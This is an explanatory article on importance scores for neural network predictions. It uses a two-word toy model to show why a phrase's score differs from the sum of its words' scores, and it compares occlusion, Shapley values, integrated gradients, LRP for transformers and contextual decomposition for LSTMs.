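# Importance scores for groups of inputs, and why a phrase's score is not the sum of its words' scores

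## What it means to score a word, a phrase and an interaction

An importance score is a number for how much one part of an input, such as a word in a sentence or a patch of an image, contributed to a neural network's prediction. People want these scores because a prediction depends on too many learned weights for anyone to follow the calculation by eye. *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) names medicine and policy-making among the fields where this opacity has limited the use of neural networks.

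Most scoring methods score single words or single pixels. Groups are harder to score because the words in a phrase change one another's effect. The score of "not good" generally differs from the score of "not" plus the score of "good", and researchers disagree about what it should be. Much of that disagreement can be shown with a model that has two words and four possible outputs.

### Scores, logits and baselines

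A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Training adjusts its weights until its answers fit a set of labelled examples. The weights then stay fixed, and importance scores describe this fixed function. Before picking a class, the classifier computes a raw number for each one, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Importance scores often refer to the logit. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, note that a phrase's contribution to a logit can be interpreted in the same way as a coefficient in logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes.

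A score of this kind applies to one prediction. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, distinguish such local explanations from global ones, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The word "good" may therefore get quite different scores in two reviews without contradiction.

The obvious way to measure a word's contribution is to remove it and see how the output changes. Covert and colleagues count 26 published methods based on this idea. Most networks cannot accept a gap in their input, so something must replace the missing word, such as a vector of zeros or the padding token that fills up short sentences. This replacement is called the baseline. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, describe it as a neutral reference that conveys an absence of signal.

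The model's output for the baseline input may not be neutral. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) examines a sentiment model whose output runs from −1 to 1. Its baseline output, produced without a review, was about 0.54, which is already positive. A score therefore measures the change from the baseline output rather than the distance from zero.

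### A model with two words

The following model is a made-up example with simple arithmetic. It takes two words, each present or absent, and returns a logit for the class "positive".

| Input | Logit |
|---|---|
| empty | 0 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "good" | 1 |
| "not good" | −2 |

Let v(S) be the logit when only the words in the group S are present and the baseline replaces everything else. Let D be the complete input and ∅ the empty one. We can use v to define two simple scores for a group.

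- Build-up score of S: v(S) − v(∅). Keep only the group and measure the change from the baseline.
- Occlusion score of S: v(D) − v(D without S). Remove only the group and measure the drop.

Build-up and occlusion each need just two runs of the model, and both work for a single word or a phrase. Covert and colleagues call one essentially the reverse of the other, since build-up adds the word or phrase to an empty input and occlusion removes it from a full one. Fumagalli and colleagues call the build-up score the "pure" effect and the occlusion score the "full" effect.

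The interaction is the group's score minus the sum of its parts' scores, all computed by the same method. A method is additive if this difference is always zero. The two-word model shows that neither build-up nor occlusion is additive.

| | "not" | "good" | Sum of the words | "not good" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Occlusion | −3 | −2 | −5 | −2 | +3 |

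In the build-up row, "not" alone scores 0 and "good" alone scores 1, but together they score −2, which is 3 less than the sum of their separate scores. In the occlusion row, removing "not" leaves "good", so "not" scores −2 − 1 = −3. Removing "good" leaves "not", so "good" scores −2 − 0 = −2. Removing both words gives the phrase a score of −2. Subtracting the sum of the word scores, −5, gives an interaction of −2 − (−5) = +3.

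Occlusion should give "good" a score of −2 here, even though "good" is a positive word, because adding it next to "not" lowers the logit from 0 to −2. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives the same kind of example with "not interesting", where occlusion assigns "interesting" a negative score because removing the word makes the sentence less negative.

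A word's score can also change from negative to positive. Fumagalli and colleagues gave their sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative build-up score, meaning that on its own it nudged the model towards a bad review. Its occlusion score was positive, meaning that in the full sentence it nudged the model towards a good review, roughly as a reader of English would expect.

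### Why the sign flips

The two interactions in the table, −3 and +3, describe the same model and the same pair of words. To see where the sign comes from, split the output for the phrase into pieces:

v("not good") = v(∅) + a + b + c

Here a is what "not" adds alone, b is what "good" adds alone, and c is the remaining effect, which appears only when both words are present. In the two-word model, a = 0, b = 1 and c = −3.

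Suppose "not" has effect a on its own, "good" has effect b, and the two share an effect c that requires both words. The build-up scores are a and b for the words and a + b + c for the phrase, so subtracting the word scores from the phrase score leaves c. Under occlusion, "not" scores a + c because removing it destroys both its own effect and the shared effect. "Good" likewise scores b + c, and the phrase still scores a + b + c. The phrase score includes c once but the sum of the word scores includes it twice, so the subtraction leaves c − 2c = −c.

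The Möbius transform from game theory generalizes this split by assigning one such remainder to every possible group of inputs. Fumagalli and colleagues use it to express each score as a weighted sum of these remainders. In their scheme, too, a single input's occlusion score includes the full value of every interaction involving that input.

With more than two inputs, the results are no longer exact mirror images. Fumagalli and colleagues use the example function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. With all three inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, build-up gives the first two inputs 1 each and the pair 3, so their interaction is +1. Occlusion gives them 3 each and the pair 4, so their interaction is −2. The sign flips as before, but the size also changes because the third input is present under occlusion, so the interaction now includes its three-way effect with the other two.

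This makes published numbers easy to misread, though it isn't a defect in either score. Murdoch and colleagues measured negation in a sentiment model by taking the score of a phrase such as "isn't very interesting" and subtracting the scores of the negation word and the phrase it negates. They did this with both leave-one-out, a form of occlusion, and their own method, contextual decomposition, which splits the network's internal activations. A positive interaction may not mean the same thing under both methods.

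Some authors avoid the sign flip by defining an interaction directly from the four outputs, as v("not good") − v("not") − v("good") + v(∅), which is −3 here. Fumagalli and colleagues use this definition even for what they call the full interaction, where the rest of the input stays in place. Their full interaction for the two-word model is therefore −3, although subtracting their full scores for the words from their full score for the phrase gives +3. In what follows, "interaction" on its own always means the difference between a group's score and the sum of its parts' scores.

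### Nonlinear and non-additive

A phrase's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores because networks are non-additive, though papers on this subject often attribute the difference to nonlinearity. Murdoch and colleagues write of non-linear interactions, Singh and colleagues of non-linear contributions, and Jin and colleagues of phrase importance as "often a non-linear combination" of word importance. This usage is understandable but loose, and Jin and colleagues specify non-additivity when they state their requirements formally.

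Here, a function is linear if it is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. It is additive if it is a sum of functions of one input each, and those functions may be nonlinear. For example, x₁² + x₂² is additive but not linear. Each input's contribution does not depend on the other input, so build-up and occlusion both give an interaction of zero for every input and every baseline.

Tsang and colleagues say that several inputs interact when the function cannot be split into a sum of parts that each leave out one of the inputs. Their example is ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU, a standard operation in neural networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the inputs are 1 and −1 and the baseline is 0. The first input alone gives 1, the second alone gives 0, and together they give 0, so the build-up interaction is −1. If both inputs are 1, the outputs are 1, 1 and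 2, and the interaction is 0. An interaction score therefore depends on the input and baseline as well as the function, so a score of zero in one sentence is weak evidence about the score in another.

Tsang and colleagues also explain why the two terms are easily confused. When a method treats each input as either present or absent, each input has only two possible values. A straight line passes through any two points, so every additive function looks linear. With two inputs, a function is additive only if a flat plane fits all four outputs. No plane fits the outputs of the two-word model, because adding "not" to "good" changes the logit by −3, while adding "not" to the empty input changes it by 0.

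Interactions also depend on the choice of output. For example, if each of two words adds exactly 4 to a two-class model's single logit, which starts at 0, there is no interaction on the logit. Converted to probabilities, the four outputs are 0.5, 0.982, 0.982 and 0.9997, and the build-up interaction is about −0.46. The conversion alone creates this interaction, because either word leaves the probability almost no room to rise when the other is added. This is a good reason to work with logits, and to check which output a paper uses before comparing its interactions with those in other papers.

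There may be no formula, however complicated, that gives a phrase's score from its words' scores, which is a second reason the term "nonlinear combination" is misleading. If the two-word model gave "not good" +2 instead of −2, the words' build-up scores would still be 0 and 1, but the phrase's score would change from −2 to +2 and the interaction from −3 to +1. No function of 0 and 1 can return both −2 and +2, so finding the phrase's score requires running the model on the phrase or looking inside the network.

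The words' occlusion scores don't determine the phrase's score either. If a model's logits are 2 for "not", 3 for "good" and 0 for both together, the words have the same occlusion scores as before, −3 for "not" and −2 for "good", but the phrase's score is 0.

A group's score and its interaction can also have opposite signs. Tsang and colleagues discuss the pair "bad" and "awful" in a negative review. The pair's score is negative, as it should be, but its interaction is positive. In a made-up example where each word alone lowers the logit by 2 and both together lower it by 3, the pair's score is −3 and its interaction is +1, because the second word lowers the logit by only 1 more instead of 2. A display that coloured the pair by its interaction would show "bad, awful" as praise. For this reason, Tsang and colleagues object to methods that use the interaction as the group's score, and the objection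 seems right for anyone who wants to know whether a phrase raised or lowered the prediction.

The same problem arises with images. Suppose a network's logit for "hockey puck" is 0 for a blank image, 0 when only a patch with a skate is shown, 0 when only a patch with the puck is shown, and 4 when both are shown. Build-up gives each patch 0, occlusion gives each patch 4, and both give the pair 4. Singh and colleagues report a similar case from a real image classifier, where their score for "puck" stood out from those for the other leading classes only when the region around the skate merged with the region around the puck.

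### What should count as a group's contribution?

In the two-word model, build-up and occlusion still give the phrase the same score, because the phrase is the entire input. In a longer text, their scores can differ. Tsang and colleagues consider "very bad" inside "not very bad". Build-up scores "very bad" without "not", while occlusion scores it with "not" present and so includes the effect of the negation. In the terms of Fumagalli and colleagues, a group's build-up score contains the effects of its members and the interactions among them, while its occlusion score also contains every interaction between its members and words outside the group.

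*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two methods remove inputs in the same way and explain the same kind of output, any difference between their scores for a single input is a weighted sum of the interactions that involve it. One example in the paper contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and absent inputs are averaged over their possible values. The first input's effect is zero alone and 3x₁x₂ when the other inputs are present. Both figures are correct, and more data or a better estimate would not make them agree. When the inputs do not interact and are statistically independent, the methods agree and the scores add up.

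The methods differ in what they count as a group's contribution, because they treat the effect it has jointly with its surroundings differently. Build-up leaves this shared effect out of the group's score, while occlusion includes all of it. Additive methods divide it among the individual words. Propagation methods follow contributions through the layers of the network and need a rule at each layer for the places where they mix.

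## The case for scores that add up

If a method divides every shared effect among the individual words, the words' scores can add up exactly to the model's output, or to its difference from the baseline output. Three common methods have this property, which is called conservation in layer-wise relevance propagation, completeness in integrated gradients and efficiency in Shapley values.

To compare the methods, we can write the two-word model as f = g(1 − 3n), where n is 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, and g is defined the same way for "good". This formula reproduces all four outputs, including −2 for "not good".

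### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to show which pixels led an image classifier to its answer. Their method, LRP for short, starts with the output f(x) and treats it as a quantity of relevance. Each neuron passes its relevance back to the neurons that fed it, layer by layer, until all of it reaches the input. Conservation requires the total to stay the same in every layer:

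f(x) = … = Σ R⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σ R⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σ R⁽¹⁾

The last sum runs over the pixels or words. To divide a neuron's relevance, the basic rule looks at what happened during the prediction. Neuron i sent neuron k the amount aᵢwᵢₖ, its activation times the weight of the connection, so k returns relevance in the same proportions:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

A neuron's own relevance is the sum of everything it receives this way. Suppose neuron k has relevance 4 and its two inputs sent it 3 and −1, a total of 2. The first input receives 4 · 3/2 = 6 and the second receives 4 · (−1)/2 = −2, and these sum to 4.

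Conservation alone does not determine the scores, as Bach and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing k's relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution would give the inputs 3 and 1. These scores also sum to 4, but the second input now seems to support a result it counted against. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy.

Most neurons also add a constant, called a bias, to what they receive. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) includes the bias in the denominator of the basic rule. The bias then absorbs some of the relevance, so the input scores no longer sum exactly to the output.

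### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives a quick importance score, but the score can miss large effects. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. It stops rising at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero, and the only input gets a score of zero.

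Their remedy is to collect gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, instead of only at the end:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output and α measures how far along the line we are. Adding up all the small changes along a path gives the total change, so the scores satisfy completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, which is usually within 5% of the true value. They advise users to check the total and add more points if it is off.

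In the two-word model, n and g rise together from 0 to 1, so n = g = α. The gradient for "good" is 1 − 3α, which averages −0.5 along the line. The gradient for "not" is −3α, which averages −1.5. The two scores sum to −2, which equals the change in the model's output.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Add the words to an empty input one at a time, note how much each word changes the output when it arrives, and average over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the formula, which in this notation is:

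φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S that does not contain input i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. In any order, the changes add up to v(D) − v(∅), so their averages do too. This property is called efficiency, though Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy.

The two-word model has two orders:

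| Order | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| "good" first | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Average | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2 |

With only two words, a word's Shapley value is the average of its build-up and occlusion scores. This equals the word's own effect plus half of the shared effect of −3, so "good" gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

Integrated gradients gave the same answer, but the methods often differ. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, while Shapley values assign half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

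Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs with each word present or absent, while integrated gradients depends on the model's gradients between those points. If the two-word model were g(1 − 3n²), its four outputs would stay the same, and so would the Shapley values, but integrated gradients would give "good" a score of 0 and "not" a score of −2.

Each method has a proof that it is the only one that meets certain requirements. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, give absent inputs a score of zero, and never lower an input's score when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every context. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only method based on a single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. These results can't settle the choice between the two. For integrated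 gradients, this is because each uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes explicit.

### What additive scores are good for

When the scores add up to a known total, we can compare each score with that total. If "not" has a score of −1.5 and the whole review changed the logit by −2, the method assigns three quarters of the change to "not". Sundararajan and colleagues think this matters most when people use the model's output as a number, such as an estimated insurance premium, and not only to choose the most likely class.

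Additive scores also let us score any phrase S without running the model again, by summing φᵢ over its words. Sundararajan and colleagues summed scores this way for a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms together contributed 46% of the prediction score, and all the other pairs contributed −3%.

A sentence of 20 words has 1,048,575 groups of words. An additive method scores them all with 20 numbers, and no one has to search for the groups that matter. The phrase scores also add up to the same total however we divide the sentence into phrases. Build-up and occlusion scores don't have this property.

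These methods need different amounts of computation. LRP needs one pass forward through the network and one pass back, and integrated gradients typically needs at most a few hundred gradients. Exact Shapley values require the model's output on every group of inputs, so the computation still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even though the reader sees only one score for each input. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate them from a sample of groups.

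### Where the sum misleads

The sum over the whole input is always right, but sums over smaller groups can be wrong. Suppose the two words appear in the sentence "not a good film", where "a" and "film" have no effect on the model. The phrase "good film" then gets a summed score of −0.5, although the model gives it +1 on its own. The phrase "not a good" gets −2, which matches its build-up and occlusion scores.

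The summed score for "good film" goes wrong because "good" interacts with "not", which is outside the phrase. Shapley values split each interaction equally among the words that take part in it. A group's summed score therefore equals its build-up score plus a share of every interaction between words inside and outside the group. That share is the fraction of the interacting words that are inside. For "good film", this gives 1 + ½(−3) = −0.5, halfway between the phrase's build-up score of 1 and its occlusion score of −2.

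Additive scores include the effects of interactions, so critics are not quite right when they sometimes say that these scores ignore them, but nobody can separate those effects out again. For example, the model −1.5n − 0.5g has no interaction, yet it gives "not good" the same total and the same two word scores as our model does. Jin and colleagues make this complaint about "not interesting", where Shapley values spread the negative score over both words and hide the fact that the combination produced it. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that they "have not addressed the interactions between the input features".

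Murdoch and colleagues found the problem in a real network trained on Yelp reviews. One review contained the phrase "used to be my favorite". "Favorite" is a strongly positive word, and its coefficient in a simple word-counting model is in the 93rd percentile, but integrated gradients and three other methods gave it neutral or highly negative scores. Murdoch and colleagues object that such scores contain information about the rest of the document "in complex, unspecified ways".

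This evidence against additivity is weaker than it looks. One of the other three methods, leave-one-out, is not additive and had the same problem. And the definition of Shapley values fully specifies how the surrounding words affect a score, even if this is hard to see in a coloured sentence.

A defender of additive scores can also reply that the context belongs in the score. In this prediction, "good" did help to lower the logit, as its occlusion score of −2 shows. Someone who wants to know what "good" does by itself can run the model on "good". In one test, which a later section describes, an additive method did better than contextual decomposition, the method Murdoch and colleagues proposed instead.

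The reply works if we want to know what each word did in this sentence, but it doesn't show how the words combine. For that, a reader needs to know that "good" is positive and that "not" reverses it.

Additivity alone does not make the score for "good" negative, however. Adding "good" first and then "not" gives scores of +1 and −3, which also sum to −2 and match how most people would describe the phrase. "Good" turns negative because Shapley values and integrated gradients do not favour one order over another. To get +1 and −3, someone must decide beforehand that "not" acts on "good" rather than the reverse, and there is no obvious way to determine this with a general method.

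### Additive scores for transformers

Much of the recent work on additive scores extends LRP to transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each attention layer combines information across tokens by computing a table of attention weights A from the text and using it to mix vectors V that carry the tokens' content, which gives the product A · V. The basic LRP rule assumes that weights are fixed after training, but A depends on the words, much as the factor 1 − 3n depends on "not".

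*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of handling the product of the attention weights A and the values V. CP-LRP, from 2022, treats A as a constant and sends all the relevance to V. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) sends half to each factor, then traces A's half back to the tokens that determined the attention weights.

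We can construct analogues of both rules in the two-word model by using 1 − 3n in place of A and g in place of V.

| Rule | "not" | "good" | Constant 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| AttnLRP | −1.5 | −1 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | −1.5 | −0.5 | none | −2 |

The negation gets no credit in the CP-LRP row, which shows why Achtibat and colleagues object to holding attention fixed. The AttnLRP row has a different defect. The two words' scores sum to −2.5, and the total is right only if we also count the score of the constant in 1 − 3n. If we expand the formula to g − 3ng, the same halving rule gives −1.5 and −0.5, so the scores depend on how the network arranges its calculation.

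Constants absorb relevance in real transformers as well. Attention weights come from a softmax, which returns 1/N for each of N inputs even when all the inputs are zero. Achtibat and colleagues treat this as a hidden bias that keeps part of the relevance. They count that part as preserved, because a bias can be treated as an extra neuron. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) take a stricter view in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* and say that the softmax rule does not conserve relevance. They also say that even ordinary LRP scores sum exactly to the logit only if all the model's biases are zero. So for most transformers, the tokens' scores add up to the output only if we include a remainder that belongs to no token.

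Tests have not shown either rule to be clearly better. Arras and colleagues asked language models to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two tokens with the highest scores. On a small Llama 3 model, it was in 88% of cases with AttnLRP and 69% with LRP with attention held fixed. On the small version of GPT-2, LRP with fixed attention did better, at 74% against 71% for AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference.

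You et al. found that CP-LRP agreed better than AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores on BERT, an older language model. Agreement with leave-one-out scores is a questionable standard for an additive method. In the two-word model, the leave-one-out scores sum to −5, but an additive method's scores must sum to the output, which is −2, so the two sets of scores cannot match.

Newer work applies the same principle more widely. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the record of operations that standard software already keeps for computing gradients, so researchers don't have to write a new version for each type of network. *RelP* (2025) uses LRP rules to find the internal components of a language model that matter for a task. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules while a model is running, to reduce false statements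 about images and other inputs.

The choice between the two treatments of attention remains open. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists DAVE, a 2026 method that again holds attention fixed. *HiLRP* (2026) traces a vision transformer's output back to an image's pixels. Its defining requirement is strict conservation, and it uses a CP-LRP rule for attention. It also guards against normalization layers, which rescale activations and can wipe out relevance deep in the network without warning.

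## Following a phrase through a recurrent network: contextual decomposition

The two LRP rules for attention differ in how they divide the result of a product between its factors. Contextual decomposition (CD) avoids this division by expanding the products inside the network into smaller products. The user picks a phrase, and CD separates the products that involve only that phrase from those that involve anything else. The phrase's score is what the phrase-only products add to the logit. Each phrase needs a new calculation because the separation depends on the phrase.

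Murdoch and colleagues developed contextual decomposition (CD) in 2018 for the long short-term memory network (LSTM), then a standard model for text. In an LSTM, one word changes another's effect largely through explicit multiplications, which CD uses to separate the words' contributions.

### How an LSTM processes a sentence

An LSTM is a recurrent network, so it processes a sentence one word at a time and uses the same weights at every step. It carries two vectors from each step to the next. The cell state c serves as memory, and the hidden state h is the part of that memory the rest of the network can use. At step t, the network combines a vector xₜ for the current word with the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁.

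| Quantity | Update | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + V₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁) | How much of the old memory to keep |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + V₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂) | How much new content to add |
| Candidate | c̃ₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + V₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃) | The new content |
| Cell state | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ | The updated memory |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W₄xₜ + V₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄) | How much of the memory to pass on |
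| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) | The part passed on |

The matrices W and V and the biases b stay fixed after training. The sigmoid function σ returns numbers between 0 and 1, tanh returns numbers between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Both states start at zero. After the last word, at step T, multiplying the hidden state by a final matrix W gives the logits, Wh_T.

When the network reaches "good" in "not good", its hidden state contains information about "not". That information can change the input gate, which scales what "good" adds to the memory.

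### Splitting the two states

CD writes each state as a sum of two parts:

hₜ = βₜ + γₜ

cₜ = βᶜₜ + γᶜₜ

The β parts contain contributions that come only from the chosen phrase, and the γ parts contain all the others, including those that involve both the phrase and something outside it. All four parts start at zero.

For the phrase "very good" in "not a very good film", β stays at zero while the network processes "not" and "a", and γ holds everything. The words "very" and "good" then contribute to β. The word "film" contributes only to γ, but the network still carries the existing β forward to the last step.

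To update the two parts, CD has to determine how much of each gate comes from the phrase. The weighted sums inside the gates are easy to split, because W₂xₜ belongs to the phrase if the current word does, and V₂hₜ₋₁ is V₂βₜ₋₁ + V₂γₜ₋₁. The sigmoid or tanh applied to each sum is harder to split because it is nonlinear. For example, tanh(1 + 1) is 0.964, but tanh(1) + tanh(1) is 1.523.

### Dividing an activation among its inputs

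Murdoch and colleagues divide the result among the inputs by averaging over every order of adding them. With two inputs, the share of y₁ is:

L(y₁) = ½[tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) point out in *Analysing Neural Language Models* that this is the Shapley calculation applied to a single activation. An activation here has at most four inputs, which can be ordered in at most 24 ways.

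For y₁ = 2 and y₂ = −1, the shares are 1.244 and −0.482. They sum to 0.762, which is tanh(1), as required. The first share is larger than 1, although tanh never exceeds 1, so a share need not be a value tanh can take.

Cell decomposition, an earlier method by Murdoch and Arthur Szlam, used a single order for inputs that have a natural one. The inputs here are β, γ, the current word and the bias, which have no natural order. Murdoch and colleagues still put the bias first in every order, because they "saw improvements" when they did.

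Jumelet and colleagues object that counting the bias first gives it too much credit. Suppose a tanh has two inputs, a bias of 1 and a phrase contribution of 1. If the bias is counted first, it gets 0.762 and the phrase gets 0.202. Averaging both orders gives each of them 0.482. They therefore average over all orders. This changed their numbers but not their conclusions.

The sigmoid returns 0.5 even when all its inputs are zero, so the decomposition also needs a rule for which term gets that 0.5. INK Lab @ USC's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020) contains a CD program that carries Murdoch's 2018 licence. That program includes the 0.5 in the bias's share, which is σ(b).

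### Sorting the products

Each gate and the candidate are now sums of a phrase part P, a context part C and a bias part B. Multiplying the input gate by the candidate gives nine products, which CD sorts as follows:

| | P of the candidate | C of the candidate | B of the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P of the input gate | β | γ | β |
| C of the input gate | γ | γ | γ |
| B of the input gate | β | γ | γ |

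Any product with a context part goes to γ. A product of a phrase part and a bias part goes to β, because it involves no word outside the phrase.

The product of two biases involves no word, and Murdoch and colleagues put it in γ. Jumelet and colleagues credit Singh and colleagues with a different convention, which assigns this product to the phrase whenever the current word is part of the phrase. The program from INK Lab @ USC also follows this second convention.

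The forget gate multiplies the old memory, which has only two parts, so there are six more products. The phrase and bias parts of the gate, multiplied by βᶜₜ₋₁, go to β. The other four go to γ. With the subscripts 1, 2 and 3 for the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate, the complete update for the phrase is:

βᶜₜ = P₁ ⊙ βᶜₜ₋₁ + B₁ ⊙ βᶜₜ₋₁ + P₂ ⊙ P₃ + P₂ ⊙ B₃ + B₂ ⊙ P₃

Jumelet and colleagues count the same 15 products and assign five to β and ten to γ. The original version has more terms because Murdoch and colleagues keep the current word separate from the previous hidden state when they average over orders. Both versions use the same sorting principle, but the shares can differ slightly.

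Here is a made-up example for one entry of the memory. The network has processed "not" and has now reached "good", and the averaging rule has divided the input gate and the candidate like this:

| | "not" | "good" | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Candidate | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |

The network adds 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to its memory. If we are scoring "good", the part for β is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56. The part for γ is −0.28, mostly because "not" lowers the gate that "good" passes through. CD thus assigns "good" twice what the network stored and counts the reduction as context.

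### From the memory to the score

To get the hidden state, CD applies the averaging rule to tanh(cₜ) and multiplies both shares by the output gate:

βₜ = oₜ ⊙ L(βᶜₜ)

γₜ = oₜ ⊙ L(γᶜₜ)

Murdoch and colleagues do not decompose the output gate. They found that expanding it like the forget gate did not improve the results. CD therefore does not sort the interactions that pass through this gate. If "not" reduces the effect of "good" by lowering oₜ, the reduction stays in the score of "good".

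The phrase's score is Wβ_T, and the remainder is Wγ_T. The two sum to the logit, apart from a final bias if the network has one. With two classes, the phrase has two scores, and Murdoch and colleagues report the difference.

CD needs no training and no gradients. Murdoch (2019) says that applying it to one phrase takes about as much computation as a forward pass through the network. *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, where he makes this comparison, also extends CD to other architectures.

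The β part still depends partly on the surrounding words, because the whole output gate multiplies it and γ appears in the averaging formula. Jin and colleagues single out the use of γ there as a flaw.

### Where the interaction comes from

The output of the two-word model, g(1 − 3n), is a product, so we can treat 1 − 3n as a gate and g as the candidate. A real gate can't equal −2, so the model represents only the multiplication step of an LSTM, without its activations. Expanding the product gives g − 3ng. For "not good", the first term is 1 and the second is −3.

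| What we score | Where g = 1 goes | Where −3ng = −3 goes | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | γ | γ | 0 | −2 |
| "good" | β | γ | 1 | −3 |
| "not good" | β | β | −2 | 0 |

The term −3ng involves both words. When we score either word alone, the other word is context, so the term goes to γ. When we score the phrase, both words are part of it, so the term goes to β. The word scores sum to 1 and the phrase scores −2, so the interaction is −2 − 1 = −3. "Good" gets a positive score here, unlike with Shapley values and integrated gradients.

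These are also the build-up scores of the two-word model. The two methods agree here because the model is a single product, but they can differ in an LSTM. For example, CD assigns the product of two biases to γ and treats it as context at the next step. If the phrase then changes the forget gate that multiplies this constant, CD assigns the resulting change to γ as well. A build-up score would include that change, because the constant is present even when the phrase is the only input.

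The averaging rule doesn't create an interaction in the simplest case. Suppose a tanh has two inputs, y₁ from "not" and y₂ from "good", and no bias. Scoring each word separately gives L(y₁) and L(y₂). Scoring the phrase puts both inputs in β and leaves γ at zero, which gives:

½[tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(0)] = tanh(y₁ + y₂)

The two word scores add up to the phrase's score, so the interaction is zero for every value of y₁ and y₂. If both inputs are 1, each word gets 0.482 and the phrase gets 0.964. Build-up would give each word 0.762 and the phrase 0.964, an interaction of −0.559. If the network uses a single activation of this sort to produce the interaction in "bad, awful", where the second word adds less than the first, CD therefore misses it.

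CD's scores add up for the nonlinear tanh but not for the product g(1 − 3n), even though the product is linear in each word when the other is fixed.

The result depends on having only two inputs. If a third word also contributes 1 to the same tanh, the first two words get 0.396 each and the pair gets 0.599, an interaction of −0.194. This happens because the averaging rule combines all the words outside the group into one input, which changes when the group grows. In a real LSTM, products are therefore the clearest source of non-additivity but not the only one.

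### Products that involve both the phrase and its context

Jumelet and colleagues argue that CD discards too much by sending every product of phrase and context to γ. They studied a language model, which predicts the next word, using sentences such as "The boys near the car greet". The verb is plural because of "boys", but the words in between determine, through the gates, when the network should use that information. The original rules therefore assign much of the influence of "boys" to γ.

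Generalised contextual decomposition lets the user choose which products to count towards the phrase's score. The main setting counts any product in which the phrase supplies the content and the context supplies the gate. If the phrase supplies the gate and the context supplies the content, the product still goes to γ.

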